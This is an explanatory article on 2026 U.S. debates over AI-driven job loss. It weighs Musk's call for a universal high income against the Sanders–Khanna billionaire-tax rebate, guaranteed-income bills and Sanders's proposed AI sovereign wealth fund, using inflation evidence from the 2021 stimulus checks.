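Musk argued that once AI and robots raise output, the government has to give people new money to avoid "massive disinflation", according to the Miami Herald. Disinflation strictly means slower inflation, but his argument is about falling prices. His conclusion follows if output grows as fast as he expects. If prices fell sharply, people with mortgages would owe the same amount while their wages fell, and many businesses would struggle to repay loans.

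Automation could make this worse, because people who lose their jobs spend less just as the supply of goods increases. Berger thinks that predictions of rapid growth and mass unemployment leave out what the extra output would be for. Musk's checks are one answer, since they would let people without wages buy it.

A central bank facing falling prices would create money anyway. It usually does so by buying bonds, which raises the price of assets owned mostly by richer people. Sending everyone an equal share of the money would be fairer. Economists have discussed this option since 1969, when Milton Friedman imagined a helicopter dropping banknotes.

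Checks that replace lost wages also don't have to add to total spending. Suppose a machine takes over a $50,000 job and produces the same goods, and the worker receives a $50,000 check and can spend as much as before. Total spending rises only if the employer or its shareholders spend the saved wages. A tax on those savings would prevent the increase, so Khanna's question has some merit even in Musk's own scenario. But Musk wants to pay everyone, and with unemployment at 4.0%, most of the money would go to people who still have their wages.

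Some policymakers take a milder version of Musk's forecast seriously. At the Jackson Hole conference in August, Kevin Warsh raised the possibility that AI lets the economy grow faster without inflation, according to the Washington Examiner's supportive opinion piece *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth* (2026). He had been more cautious as a nominee, when MeriTalk's *Federal Reserve Nominee Warsh Says AI Is Reshaping the Economy* reported his view that AI might ease inflation over time but that the Federal Reserve lacked the data to count on it.

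The AI boom may have pushed some prices up so far. InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals 'American Ingenuity'* cited growing evidence that AI demand was making technology more expensive, and a warning from Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr that the boom could be inflationary in the near term. Annual inflation rose from 3.6% in September to 3.8% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). This evidence doesn't disprove a forecast about an economy full of robots, but large checks paid with new money in 2026 would have worsened inflation.

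### Bankruptcy, new jobs and land

Sanjeev Sanyal, a former top economic adviser at India's finance ministry, rejected Musk's post the week it appeared. He wrote that a universal high income "will bankrupt any government that attempts it", Fox Business reported. The United States would not have to go bankrupt, because a government that borrows in its own currency can always create the money to pay its debts. But it would risk high inflation, or very high interest payments if it tried to borrow $13.5 trillion a year from investors. Sanyal is still right that the government could not afford checks of that size unless output grew about as fast as Musk expects.

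Sanyal also accused Musk of assuming that an economy has a fixed number of jobs and a fixed demand for goods. Pavithran writes in *'Best way' to handle mass AI layoffs?* that Sanyal argued that, by the same logic, modern economies would already have no jobs and no inflation. When machines make some goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, which creates work. He thinks governments should rely on flexible labour markets and easy insolvency rules, so that workers and money can move to new industries.

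That has been true of past technologies, which replaced people at some tasks while people remained better at others. Musk forecasts that AI and robots will be able to do the new jobs too. If so, demand for new goods would create work for machines, but not necessarily for people. Sanyal's examples don't rule this out, though the evidence on jobs up to December 2026 fits his view better than Musk's.

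Pratyush Rai, who runs the company Merlin AI, objected that if everyone gets a large check, "everyone's competing for the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle". Robots can build more houses, but they can't make more land in central Manhattan. Average prices could therefore stay stable while housing becomes much more expensive. For example, if housing takes a third of spending, a 40% rise in its price would be offset by a 20% fall in the price of everything else.

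Rai's point is a strong reply to Musk's remark that everyone could have a penthouse, but a weaker objection to checks in general. An extra $50,000 doubles the income of someone on $50,000 and adds only 5% to the income of someone on $1 million, so poorer people could outbid richer people more often than they can now. Poorer people would gain even if the amount of land stayed the same. Landowners would gain too, because rents and land prices would rise.

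### What the 2021 checks did to prices

The closest real-world test of Musk's claim is the $1,400 payment that Congress approved in March 2021, which followed two smaller rounds in 2020. The government borrowed the money while the Federal Reserve was creating money to buy large amounts of government debt. Consumer prices rose by 7% in 2021, and annual inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022. Economists still disagree about how much of this inflation the checks caused.

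Òscar Jordà and colleagues (2022), in *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?*, compared the United States with other rich countries, which had similar supply problems but gave households less support. They estimated that pandemic support added about 3 percentage points to US inflation by the end of 2021. François de Soyres and colleagues (2022), in *Fiscal policy and excess inflation during Covid-19*, put the figure at about 2.5 points.

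Other economists give government spending a smaller role. Régis Barnichon and colleagues (2021) predicted that the American Rescue Plan, the $1.9 trillion law that included the $1,400 checks, would add only about 0.3 percentage points a year to inflation. In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the early surge to energy and food prices and to shortages of goods such as cars. But strong demand may have helped cause those shortages, so their method could understate the effect of the checks.

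None of these estimates separates the effect of the checks from that of other support. The three rounds of checks came to roughly $800 billion, about a sixth of federal pandemic spending. If their effect on inflation was proportional to their share of spending, Jordà and colleagues' estimate implies that they added about half a percentage point. That is modest, but the illustrative $50,000 payments would cost more than 30 times as much each year as the one-time $1,400 round.

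People would probably also spend a larger share of a permanent income than they did of their 2021 checks, because someone who expects a check every month has less reason to save each one. In surveys by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, households reported spending only about a quarter of the 2021 checks and saving the rest or using it to pay off debt.

The experience of 2021 is also a problem for Khanna. His $3,000 checks would cost between 2.3% and 2.8% of GDP on the more realistic estimates, compared with about 1.8% for the $1,400 round, and the government would send them more than a year before the billionaire tax brought in any money. In March 2021 unemployment was 6%, so idle workers were available to produce more. In November 2026 the economy was "either at or very near full employment", according to an economist quoted by Rainey. The first Sanders–Khanna check would therefore probably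 add to inflation for a while, even if a tax eventually paid for it.

### Which taxes would hold prices down

Widerquist calls Musk's prediction of no inflation "wishful thinking". He wants a well-targeted tax to reduce wealthier people's spending as those who gain from the checks spend more. Such a tax is partly a way to free up goods and workers for the people who gain.

A tax on billionaires would do that badly because they spend only a small part of their wealth. After paying $42 billion, Musk would probably still buy much the same food, houses and aircraft. To pay the tax, he would sell shares to other investors, who would mostly use savings. The government would then send the money to people who spend far more of it, so total spending would rise even though the government's budget balanced.

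Taxing people who spend most of their incomes would do more to hold prices down than taxing billionaires. Widerquist suggests that the top 1%, 10% or 20% should be willing to pay more. A household earning $250,000 that paid an extra $10,000 in tax would probably spend less on holidays, restaurants or a new car. Khanna's tax spares such households, which helps it politically but also means it would do little to offset the inflationary effect of the checks.

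### What a poverty-level income would cost

A universal income can cost much less than the total of its payments, because many people would pay for their own checks through taxes. That total is the gross cost. The net cost is the amount that moves from people who lose overall to people who gain. Suppose three people each receive $10,000 and a 15% tax on earnings funds the payments.

| Earnings | Tax | Payment | Overall effect |
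|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $10,000 | +$10,000 |
| $40,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | +$4,000 |
| $160,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 | −$14,000 |

The gross cost is $30,000, but the net cost is $14,000, because the two people with earnings pay $16,000 in tax that they get back.

Widerquist and Rossbach's estimate that ending official poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP must refer to net cost. It comes to about $850 billion, or $2,500 per resident, far too little to pay everyone a poverty-line income, which is about $16,000 for someone living alone. In an earlier paper by Widerquist, *The Cost of Basic Income* (2017), paying $12,000 to each adult and $6,000 to each child had a gross cost of $3.4 trillion but a net cost of $539 billion. The calculation assumed that people who gained overall would pay half of their other earnings in tax until the tax cancelled out the payment.

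Tax rates that high could lead some people to work less, which would raise the true cost. Still, Widerquist is right that economic growth has made ending poverty more affordable. He and Rossbach calculate that the net cost was over 9% of GDP half a century ago, and he thinks the same share today would pay for "a pretty high UBI".

Musk can't use the 2.67% figure to show that his checks are cheap. The net cost is low only because taxes take the payment back from people who don't need it. If the government created the money and raised no taxes, everyone, including Musk, would keep the full amount, and the gross cost would determine how much new money entered the economy.

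Khanna's tax alone couldn't pay for a poverty-level income either. Its first-year revenue would cover about 43% of the $850 billion by the sponsors' estimate and about 22% by Pomerleau's. Most of the rest would have to come from people who aren't billionaires.

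## How other progressives responded in April 2026

Few of the progressives who responded to Musk objected to giving people money. Some doubted that he and other billionaires would help pay for it. Others thought cash was not enough and wanted secure jobs, shorter hours or a say in how employers use AI.

### Would the billionaires pay?

Sanders asked Musk how he would fund a universal high income while opposing a 5% tax on his $817 billion fortune, according to Cryptonewz, which copied its story from the cryptocurrency site BeInCrypto. The story paraphrases Sanders's post, so his exact words are uncertain. In July, Sanders similarly urged Musk to support the tax if Musk believed that money would be obsolete by 2036, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Challenges Elon Musk's 'Money Won't Matter' Claim* (2026).

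The tax on that fortune would cover $3,000 checks for about 13.6 million people, or 4% of the population, so taxing Musk alone couldn't fund even Khanna's starting point. Sanders's argument was mainly about fairness, since a man who expects money to stop mattering would give up little by paying. Musk could reply that he values his shares for the control they give him over his companies, not for what they could buy. That would do little to reassure people on the left who worry about his power as much as his wealth.

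Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York told Semafor she was "skeptical about their willingness to pay or incur the taxes necessary" for such payments, and said the taxes "would have to target AI". Khanna had asked Musk about a tax on billionaires, which would reach AI companies only through their richest owners.

Semafor published a proposal for an "AI Dividend", which would fund direct payments through government shares in leading AI companies and a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. The payments would start automatically when economic indicators reached set levels. A token tax would be easier to collect than a tax on hidden wealth, because AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. But a hospital using AI to help its nurses with paperwork would pay the same rate as a company using it to close a call centre.

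OpenAI had partly met Ocasio-Cortez's condition. In April it proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labour and the returns from AI, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). But a proposal is easy to publish, and she doubted whether the company's owners would accept an actual tax. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had moved from favouring cash to favouring "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of AI's computing power that they would have to sell if they needed money for rent.

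Andrew Yang, who made universal basic income famous in his 2020 Democratic presidential campaign, was more positive. He wrote that "AI will wind up funding universal income" and added, "Let's make that happen ASAP." Fox Business called this tepid support. Yang didn't say which tax he had in mind. In 2020 he proposed $1,000 a month for every adult, funded largely by a value-added tax, which falls on what people buy. Such a tax would hold down consumer spending more than Khanna's would, but poorer households would also pay some of it.

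### Distrust and a welcome

Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey, who had a guaranteed-income bill before Congress, was suspicious of the billionaires' motives. "I don't think it's out of charity. It's out of business," she told Semafor. An essay in Arab News suggests a possible business reason, which is that people will need another source of income to keep buying things if wages disappear.

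Some campaigners for basic income were just as wary. Scott Santens, who runs a nonprofit that promotes it, called Musk's post "a marketing tactic", according to Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*, which quoted the Washington Post. Widerquist expected no more than "a tweet" from current or former members of the Trump administration, and did not count on Democratic politicians either. But he agreed with Musk that a high universal income was the best policy.

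Musk's leadership of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in 2025 added to the distrust. DOGE cut federal staff and spending, and Semafor reported that this had "poisoned the well" among many Democrats. His cuts to existing programmes are a fair reason to question whether he should be trusted on a much larger one.

Representative Ilhan Omar of Minnesota, by contrast, said, "Welcome on board," and added that it was important for "people like them to become part of the effort", though she did not say that she trusted them. Supporters of a guaranteed income had made little progress in Congress, so she had reason to want powerful allies.

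### The guaranteed-income bills

Watson Coleman and Omar had both sponsored plans much more detailed than Musk's. The table compares their plans with the check Khanna offered as a first step.

| Plan | Who would get money | Amount | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson Coleman's pilot | 10,000 taxpayers aged 18 to 65 | Local rent for a two-bedroom home, every month | 3 years |
| Omar's local pilots | Residents chosen by at least 500 local programmes | At least $50 per payment | Up to 5 years |
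| Omar's national income | Most adults, with less for high earners | $1,200 a month | No end date |
| Sanders–Khanna rebate | Most people below the income limits | $3,000 | Once |

Watson Coleman introduced the *Guaranteed Income Pilot Program Act of 2025* in October 2025 with 11 other House Democrats. The health department would choose 20,000 people, pay half of them, and use the other half as a control group. A recipient living where a two-bedroom home costs $1,700 a month would get $20,400 a year, and would not lose food assistance or Medicaid because of it. The bill has no income test, though the department could add one when choosing participants.

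The bill authorises $495 million a year for five years. At an average rent of $1,700 a month, the payments would cost about $204 million a year, leaving about $291 million a year for research and for higher payments to participants in expensive cities.

The pilot could show how a regular income affects people's health, housing and work. It couldn't test Musk's claim about inflation, because payments to 10,000 people are far too small to move national prices. Participants would know that the money would stop after three years, so they would have less reason to leave a job than people with a permanent income.

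Ocasio-Cortez was an original cosponsor of an earlier version of the bill, the *Guaranteed Income Pilot Program Act of 2021*, but was not a sponsor when Watson Coleman reintroduced it. Her doubts in April 2026 were therefore about the billionaires and not necessarily about cash payments.

Omar's *SUPPORT Act of 2021* was far more ambitious. It would have started with $500 million a year for local pilots, run by local governments or by lenders that serve poor areas. That would have paid about 83,000 people $500 a month, before administrative costs. A national income program would have followed in 2028, with free Federal Reserve accounts for people who had no bank account to receive the money.

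The national income in Omar's plan used the same thresholds as the Sanders–Khanna check but shrank much more slowly, by 5 cents for each dollar above them. A single person earning $100,000 would have received $13,150 a year from Omar's plan but would get nothing from the Sanders–Khanna bill. Single people earning up to $363,000 would have received some money under Omar's plan.

News outlets such as FOX 7 Austin, in *Bill would send US adults 'guaranteed income'* (2021), reported that the bill would also pay $600 a month for each child, but the amount in the bill's text is $600 a year. This may be a drafting mistake, since the bill converts the adult payment of $1,200 a month to $14,400 a year but leaves the child's amount at $600.

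Omar's bill died in committee. She argued for it again in 2023 as "an income floor for everyone", according to the Washington Examiner's *Stimulus check update* (2023). She and two other Democrats have also proposed the *End Child Poverty Act*, which would provide $458 a month for every child under 19 (Congressional Progressive Caucus, 2026).

Neither Omar's 2021 bill nor Watson Coleman's pilot included a tax. Congress could fund the pilot from the ordinary budget because it is so small. But Omar's national plan, at $14,400 for every adult, would cost up to $3.9 trillion a year, more than half of all federal spending and over ten times what Sanders and Khanna expect their tax to raise in its first year. It therefore had the same funding gap that Khanna found in Musk's proposal.

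### The case for a floor under incomes

In *Rep. Watson Coleman Reintroduces Bill to Establish a Guaranteed Income* (Office of Rep. Bonnie Watson Coleman, 2025), Watson Coleman argued that the pandemic checks had shown the government could "build a floor" under people's incomes, and she wanted to make that floor permanent. Her bill cites census data showing that, between December 2020 and April 2021, the number of people short of food fell by over 40% and financial instability fell by 45%. The checks probably explain a good part of these declines, but employers were also hiring again as vaccines arrived.

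Local trials give better evidence, because many compare people who get money with similar people who don't. The best-known American trial began in Stockton, California, where Mayor Michael Tubbs arranged two years of payments to more than 100 low-income residents. Cities in 35 states followed, according to *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy* (Smith, 2026). Republicans then tried to ban the programmes, and by May 2026 Smith thought the movement was "on life support". Backing from a prominent ally of Republicans could help it, which is another argument for Omar's approach.

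The New Republic says that hundreds of trials have had positive results. One of the largest, which Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and its results were less encouraging. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Sarah Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that stress and access to food improved at first, but the gains faded. The money still helped people pay for food, rent and transport, so these results are stronger evidence against large promises about what cash can do than against giving people cash.

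### Using AI to support workers

Sanders and Khanna had set out a broader case on 14 April, in a discussion with Naomi Klein that the Sanders Institute streamed online. According to Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein, Bernie Sanders, and Ro Khanna Roundtable Explores Future of AI*, Sanders opened by asking whether people believed Musk and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos were developing AI to improve workers' lives. He said Bezos wanted to raise $100 billion to automate factories and replace Amazon's 600,000 workers with robots.

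Klein thought the executives wanted to be "free from their workers", who can organise and push back. She said AI appealed to the executives because they could become "trillionaires with virtually no employees". On her account, automation lowers owners' wage bills and also removes the people who could go on strike.

Klein did not reject the idea of cash payments. If people who lost their jobs could rely on a guaranteed income, health care and a secure home, she said, "we'd be having a different conversation".

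Khanna accused technology executives of using AI to eliminate workers and maximise profits. He wanted people to use it to make workers more productive instead. The payroll data on young workers give some support to this distinction. In May, Khanna told graduates at Suffolk University in Boston that AI must serve "workers, not billionaires" (Angelo, 2026, *Ro Khanna blames 'clueless' boomers for Gen Z booing AI*).

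It is harder to say how the government could make employers choose one use over the other. Sanders and Khanna disagreed about one possible step, pausing the expansion of AI data centres. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the expansion until policymakers caught up. Khanna preferred to "steer" AI, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *'Slow this thing down'*. He pointed to Singapore, which approves new data centres selectively. A pause might give workers more time, but neither policy would stop a company from using existing AI to replace its staff.

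The AI Dividend proposal would act on that decision more directly, by reducing tax write-offs for AI investment that leads to less work. It argues that the tax code rewards companies for replacing people. That is partly right. Companies can deduct both wages and software, but they owe payroll tax on wages, which adds $4,590 to the cost of employing someone on $60,000. Removing a write-off would be hard in practice, because the tax authority would have to decide whether AI or falling sales had caused a company to cut jobs.

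### Jobs, hours and unions

Some left-wing economists would rather guarantee people a job than an income. Under a job guarantee, the government offers paid work to anyone who wants it. If the public job paid $20 an hour, a warehouse paying $16 would lose staff until it raised its wages. Tcherneva (2026), an economist at the Levy Economics Institute, once valued the idea mainly as a way to steady the economy in recessions. She now sees it as a way to set a minimum standard for all jobs, alongside wage laws and bargaining across whole industries. She argues that employers keep work insecure to hold down costs, and that neither a basic income nor a job guarantee would change that alone.

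A job guarantee would cost much less than a universal income. Paying $20 an hour, full time, to the 6.9 million people who were unemployed in November 2026 would cost about $287 billion a year. Supervision, materials and applicants from worse jobs would add to this. The policy would not help people who are too ill to work or who care for relatives, unless the government counted that care as a job. If robots became better than people at nearly everything, the government would struggle to find work that needed doing.

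Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) notes that a basic income and a job guarantee have more in common than this dispute suggests. Supporters intend both to be open to everyone, without the surveillance of many welfare programmes. Both also need a rule about who counts as "everyone", and a residency requirement could exclude more people than the work-history rules of older programmes.

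A shorter working week would let people who still have jobs take some of AI's gains as free time. Sanders proposed a 32-hour standard week without loss of pay in 2024, and OpenAI's April plan included a four-day week. If an employee earns $1,000 for 40 hours, cutting the week to 32 hours at the same pay raises the cost of each hour from $25 to $31.25. The employer breaks even if AI raises output per hour by 25%. If output rises by less, the employer has another reason to automate the job. People already unemployed gain only if the employer hires more staff to cover the lost hours.

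The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to the unions, argued in May that the real cause of inequality is employers' excessive power, and that blaming AI distracts from it. It wanted stronger unemployment insurance and other social insurance, fewer barriers to forming unions, and low unemployment, so that workers can demand more. Two union leaders who spoke at an OpenAI event in March emphasized training and certification more. Retraining helps when AI moves work from one occupation to another, but much less if AI reduces the need for workers everywhere.

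### Does cash leave the owners in charge?

In *Beyond Redistribution*, an article for the Law and Political Economy Project, Liu objects that technology executives treat job losses as inevitable when people could choose otherwise. A company with 1,000 call-centre workers could use AI to answer every call, or to help its staff answer more difficult ones. A basic income would support the workers if the company dismissed them, but would give them no vote on whether it did. The owners would keep control of the technology and the data.

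The Arab News essay made a similar complaint about Altman, who wants to share the returns from AI but does not propose giving workers control of OpenAI. On this view, even a generous universal income is a poor settlement, because people give up their influence over the economy and receive an allowance that someone else can change.

Sanders's remarks about campaign money show why that might matter. At the roundtable he said $400 million in AI money had already gone into the 2026 elections. Three days later, Common Dreams quoted him giving a lower figure, $300 million in planned spending by the industry, and complaining that consultants were pressing Democrats not to antagonise it. If AI companies can influence Congress with such spending, people who live on federal checks would have reason to worry about the next budget.

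Alaska's experience supports this concern. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor roughly halved it to save money. But Congress has rarely cut Social Security pensions, which almost every family expects to receive. A universal payment might be similarly hard to cut, whereas a temporary pilot for 10,000 people would be easy to end.

Widerquist argued in a 2013 book that a basic income gives people "the power to say no" to bad jobs, because they can afford to wait for a better one. The small fall in working hours in Texas and Illinois fits this argument, although critics see it as a drawback. A worker with a basic income of $1,000 a month can also stay on strike longer.

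That power depends on employers needing workers. A strike by 1,000 call-centre workers achieves little if AI can take every call the next morning. Like cash, union rights and shorter hours would then do much less to help workers bargain. At the end of 2026 employers still needed most of their workers, and both cash and stronger unions could improve people's bargaining position. If Musk's forecast came true, people would have to rely on their votes or on owning part of the companies.

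Neither prospect is a good reason to refuse the money. $12,000 buys a family the same food whether the billionaire who supported the payment was generous or wanted customers, so Watson Coleman's suspicion about motives has little bearing on whether the checks would help. Ocasio-Cortez's doubt matters more, because a billionaire who wants the checks but fights the tax could leave the payments small, temporary or unfunded.

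The source of the money also affects how much power the owners keep. If the government created the money for Musk's checks, he would keep all his shares and their votes. A 5% wealth tax would probably weaken his control gradually, as he sold shares to pay it, but few of those shares would go to workers or the public. In June, Sanders proposed a public fund that would itself own part of the AI companies.

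## Direct payments or public ownership of AI companies: the dispute of June 2026

On 1 June 2026, Sanders announced a proposal for a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns can pay for services or dividends to citizens. He introduced the bill on 18 June. AI companies would owe a 50% tax in shares instead of cash. The income from those shares could pay for checks, so the fund was another possible answer to Khanna's question about who would pay. On the weekend of 20–21 June, Musk wrote that it would be better for the Treasury to send people money directly, but he didn't say where the Treasury would get the money.

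In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argued that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity", so the wealth it generates must benefit humanity. He wanted the public to have power over the companies as well as money from them. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a statement from his Senate office, he said Americans must be able to slow AI down.

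The opening findings of Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quote Musk's April post about universal high income as evidence that industry leaders want such a fund. But Musk had asked only for checks, and his post did not mention a fund or public ownership.

### What the bill would do

The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robots, or very large AI models. A model counts as very large if training it took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a scale the largest models had reached by 2023. A maker of AI-guided factory robots with $250 million in sales would owe half its shares, although Sanders's office calls the targets "the largest AI companies".

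A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and only that part would owe the tax. The two parts could not share a director or executive. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February, would probably have to separate from it, and Musk could then run only one of the two companies.

The companies would pay in newly issued shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, an analysis by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company.

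Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company would owe more shares whenever it issued new ones to investors or employees. If it raised $10 billion by selling shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. The fund would still own half of a company that now had $10 billion more in cash, so the other shareholders would in effect have given the fund $5 billion. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares.

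A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, including the shares with extra votes that many founders use to keep control. With half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder proposal that needs a majority, and it would need only a little outside support to pass its own.

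Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The payment figure is based on 5% of the fund, or $350 billion, which is about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. But the bill does not guarantee these payments. Congress would have to approve the spending and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead.

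Finding $350 billion in cash could also be difficult. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares, so the fund would depend largely on dividends. A company that pays the fund a dividend normally has to pay its other shareholders at the same rate, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total for the fund to receive $350 billion. Many AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends because they are spending heavily on growth.

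Sanders was the bill's only sponsor, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action after 18 June, when the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, but the broader idea of sharing AI profits with the public had supporters in the industry.

### Trump and Vance on government stakes

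President Trump had already shown interest in a government stake in AI companies, saying on 5 June that it could be "a partnership with the American public", according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). In February 2025 he had ordered his administration to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but it had not set one up.

The White House was discussing a voluntary version, in which OpenAI would donate shares to a public investment fund, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025 and that the returns could pay dividends to all American households. An analyst in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that Altman might also want to please Trump or win government contracts. Companies could choose how much to donate, whereas Sanders's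 tax would set the share at half.

When Steven Bartlett mentioned Sanders's call for 50% public ownership in a podcast interview, Vice President JD Vance replied, "The president, by the way, likes that idea too," but added, "I don't know that he would say 50%." The Singju Post, which transcribed the interview, dated it 18 June. Vance was reporting Trump's opinion and did not commit the administration to a plan.

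Vance was much less keen on taxing AI companies after they had grown rich. He was "very skeptical" that the government could let them accumulate trillions of dollars for 10 or 20 years and then redistribute the money to workers. He argued that taking from some people and giving to others makes the poor subservient to the rich. He wanted workers to have "a seat at the table" and called labour unions an important model, but admitted he hadn't worked out how this would function with AI. He expected AI to cause "mass inequality" rather than mass unemployment.

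His objection applies to both Musk's checks and Khanna's. A public stake partly answers it, because the public's claim on the profits would not depend on passing a new tax after the companies had become powerful. But Sanders's bill would not give individuals shares or votes, so they would still rely on Congress to send the money. The bill would also give a seat to a federal commission rather than to workers.

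### Musk's alternative

Musk wrote on X, "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury," according to The American Bazaar (2026). The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* dates the post to 21 June. Musk was replying to a discussion about government oversight of AI, and "better" suggests he was rejecting a government stake. He gave the same reason as in April, that AI and robots would increase output faster than the money supply, and wrote that the government would "desperately be fighting deflation".

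Musk had said who would send the money but not who would provide it. The Miami Herald article reports that even sympathetic readers had struggled to find a dollar figure or a funding plan in his work.

Other AI executives had been more specific. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Amodei suggesting that governments could pay for a universal basic income by taxing the companies involved or raising capital gains tax.

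Musk's approach has advantages over Sanders's. The government could send checks without running companies or waiting for dividends, and people would not have to trust a federal commission with decisions about AI. Musk also has a personal interest in this approach, since he would keep all his shares and votes, but that doesn't make the objections to government ownership wrong.

### How a stock levy differs from a wealth tax

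Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has a billion shares at $1,000 each. The founder owns 20%, a teachers' pension fund owns 1%, and no other shareholder is a billionaire.

Under Sanders's stock levy, the company would issue another billion shares and give them to the public fund. The business would be worth the same, so each share would be worth about $500. If the company then paid out 4% of its value each year, or $40 billion, the fund would receive $20 billion, or $59 for each American. Paying everyone $1,000 would take 17 companies of this size.

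The Sanders–Khanna wealth tax would instead charge the founder 5% of the value of these shares every year. This table compares the two.

| | Stock levy | 5% wealth tax |
|---|---|---|
| Founder with $200 billion in shares | Loses $100 billion at once | Owes $10 billion in the first year |
| Pension fund with $10 billion in shares | Loses $5 billion | Owes nothing |
| What the public gets in the first year | $500 billion in shares and a $20 billion payout | $10 billion in cash |
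| If the share price then halves | Yearly payout falls to $10 billion | Founder's next bill falls to about $5 billion |
| Who gets the votes | The public fund gets half | Whoever buys the founder's shares |

At first, the wealth tax takes much less from the founder than the stock levy does. If the share price stayed flat and the founder sold shares each year to pay the tax, the holding would halve in 13 to 14 years. The government would collect about $80 billion from the tax over the first ten years. The stock levy would bring in $200 billion in payouts over the same period, and the public would still own half the company. The main reason the levy raises more is that it takes shares from everyone who owns part of the company, including teachers saving for retirement.

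A stock levy also avoids two practical problems with a wealth tax. Nobody has to sell shares to raise cash, which had worried Khanna in the case of start-up founders. And the government does not need to value a private company to collect half its shares. It would have to estimate the value to calculate the fund's yearly 5% payout, but a mistake would not give any owner the wrong tax bill.

Sanders may also have made the levy easier to defend constitutionally by presenting it in the bill as an excise on AI activity, which is close to what some law professors had recommended for a wealth tax. Opponents could still argue that taking half a company's shares without compensation is an unconstitutional seizure of property.

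Share prices affect both plans, but the government keeps whatever cash a wealth tax has already raised, while the value of shares collected through a stock levy continues to rise and fall. If AI companies became ten times as valuable, as Musk's forecasts for the economy might suggest, the $20 billion payout in the example would become $200 billion. If AI disappointed investors, the payout would shrink, but fewer people would probably have lost their jobs to it. A public stake would therefore work somewhat like insurance against job losses from AI, and it fits Musk's forecast better than a tax on today's fortunes does.

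Sanders's office goes too far in claiming that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The public would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any loss in value, although the government couldn't lose invested money because it would not have paid for its shares. A 30% drop across the industry would reduce the fund to $4.9 trillion and the yearly payment from about $1,030 to $720.

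### Dilution and government control

Critics object most directly to the dilution, which would halve existing shareholders' stakes. Someone with $20,000 of AI shares in a retirement account would lose $10,000 and need almost ten years of Sanders's payments to get it back, while someone with no shares would gain from the first check. Whether this is fair depends on whether the public already has a claim on the companies. Sanders thinks it does, because the companies built AI from other people's work without paying for it. But that argument is weaker for a robot maker or chip company than for a company that trains models on books and songs.

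The Center Square reported warnings that the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and push AI work abroad. The bill would still tax an American AI company that reincorporated overseas if its former shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed mainly in the United States and it kept a significant business there. It exempts companies with substantial operations in their new country. The bill would do little to stop founders from starting new companies in cities such as London or Toronto.

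The American Action Forum also worries about who would control the companies. The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at shareholders' expense, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The think tank fears that suppliers would win contracts through White House connections rather than better products. It notes that the Trump administration had already taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies.

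Sanders's bill would have given Trump and his party a great deal of influence over the companies. The president would have appointed all seven members of the commission from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, both Republicans in 2026. Supporters can point to the bill's protections, which would have limited each party to four members, let the president remove members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, and required the commission to publish its votes every quarter.

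Sanders's two aims could also conflict. If the commission slowed automation to protect workers, the companies might earn less and the fund might pay smaller checks. If people came to rely on the checks, they would have a reason to support automation that put other people out of work. Congress could avoid much of the problem by giving the fund nonvoting shares, but Sanders would lose the power over AI that he wants.

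### Could the government regulate companies it owned?

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that a government with a stake in AI companies could not regulate them neutrally. He points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the federal government buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. A safety rule that delayed a profitable product would reduce the government's income.

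Governments already have conflicts like this because they tax company profits, but a 50% stake would make the conflict much larger and tie particular payments to particular companies. Sanders would put the shares under a separate commission, which offers some protection, but the commission would be part of the Treasury and Congress would still decide how to spend the money.

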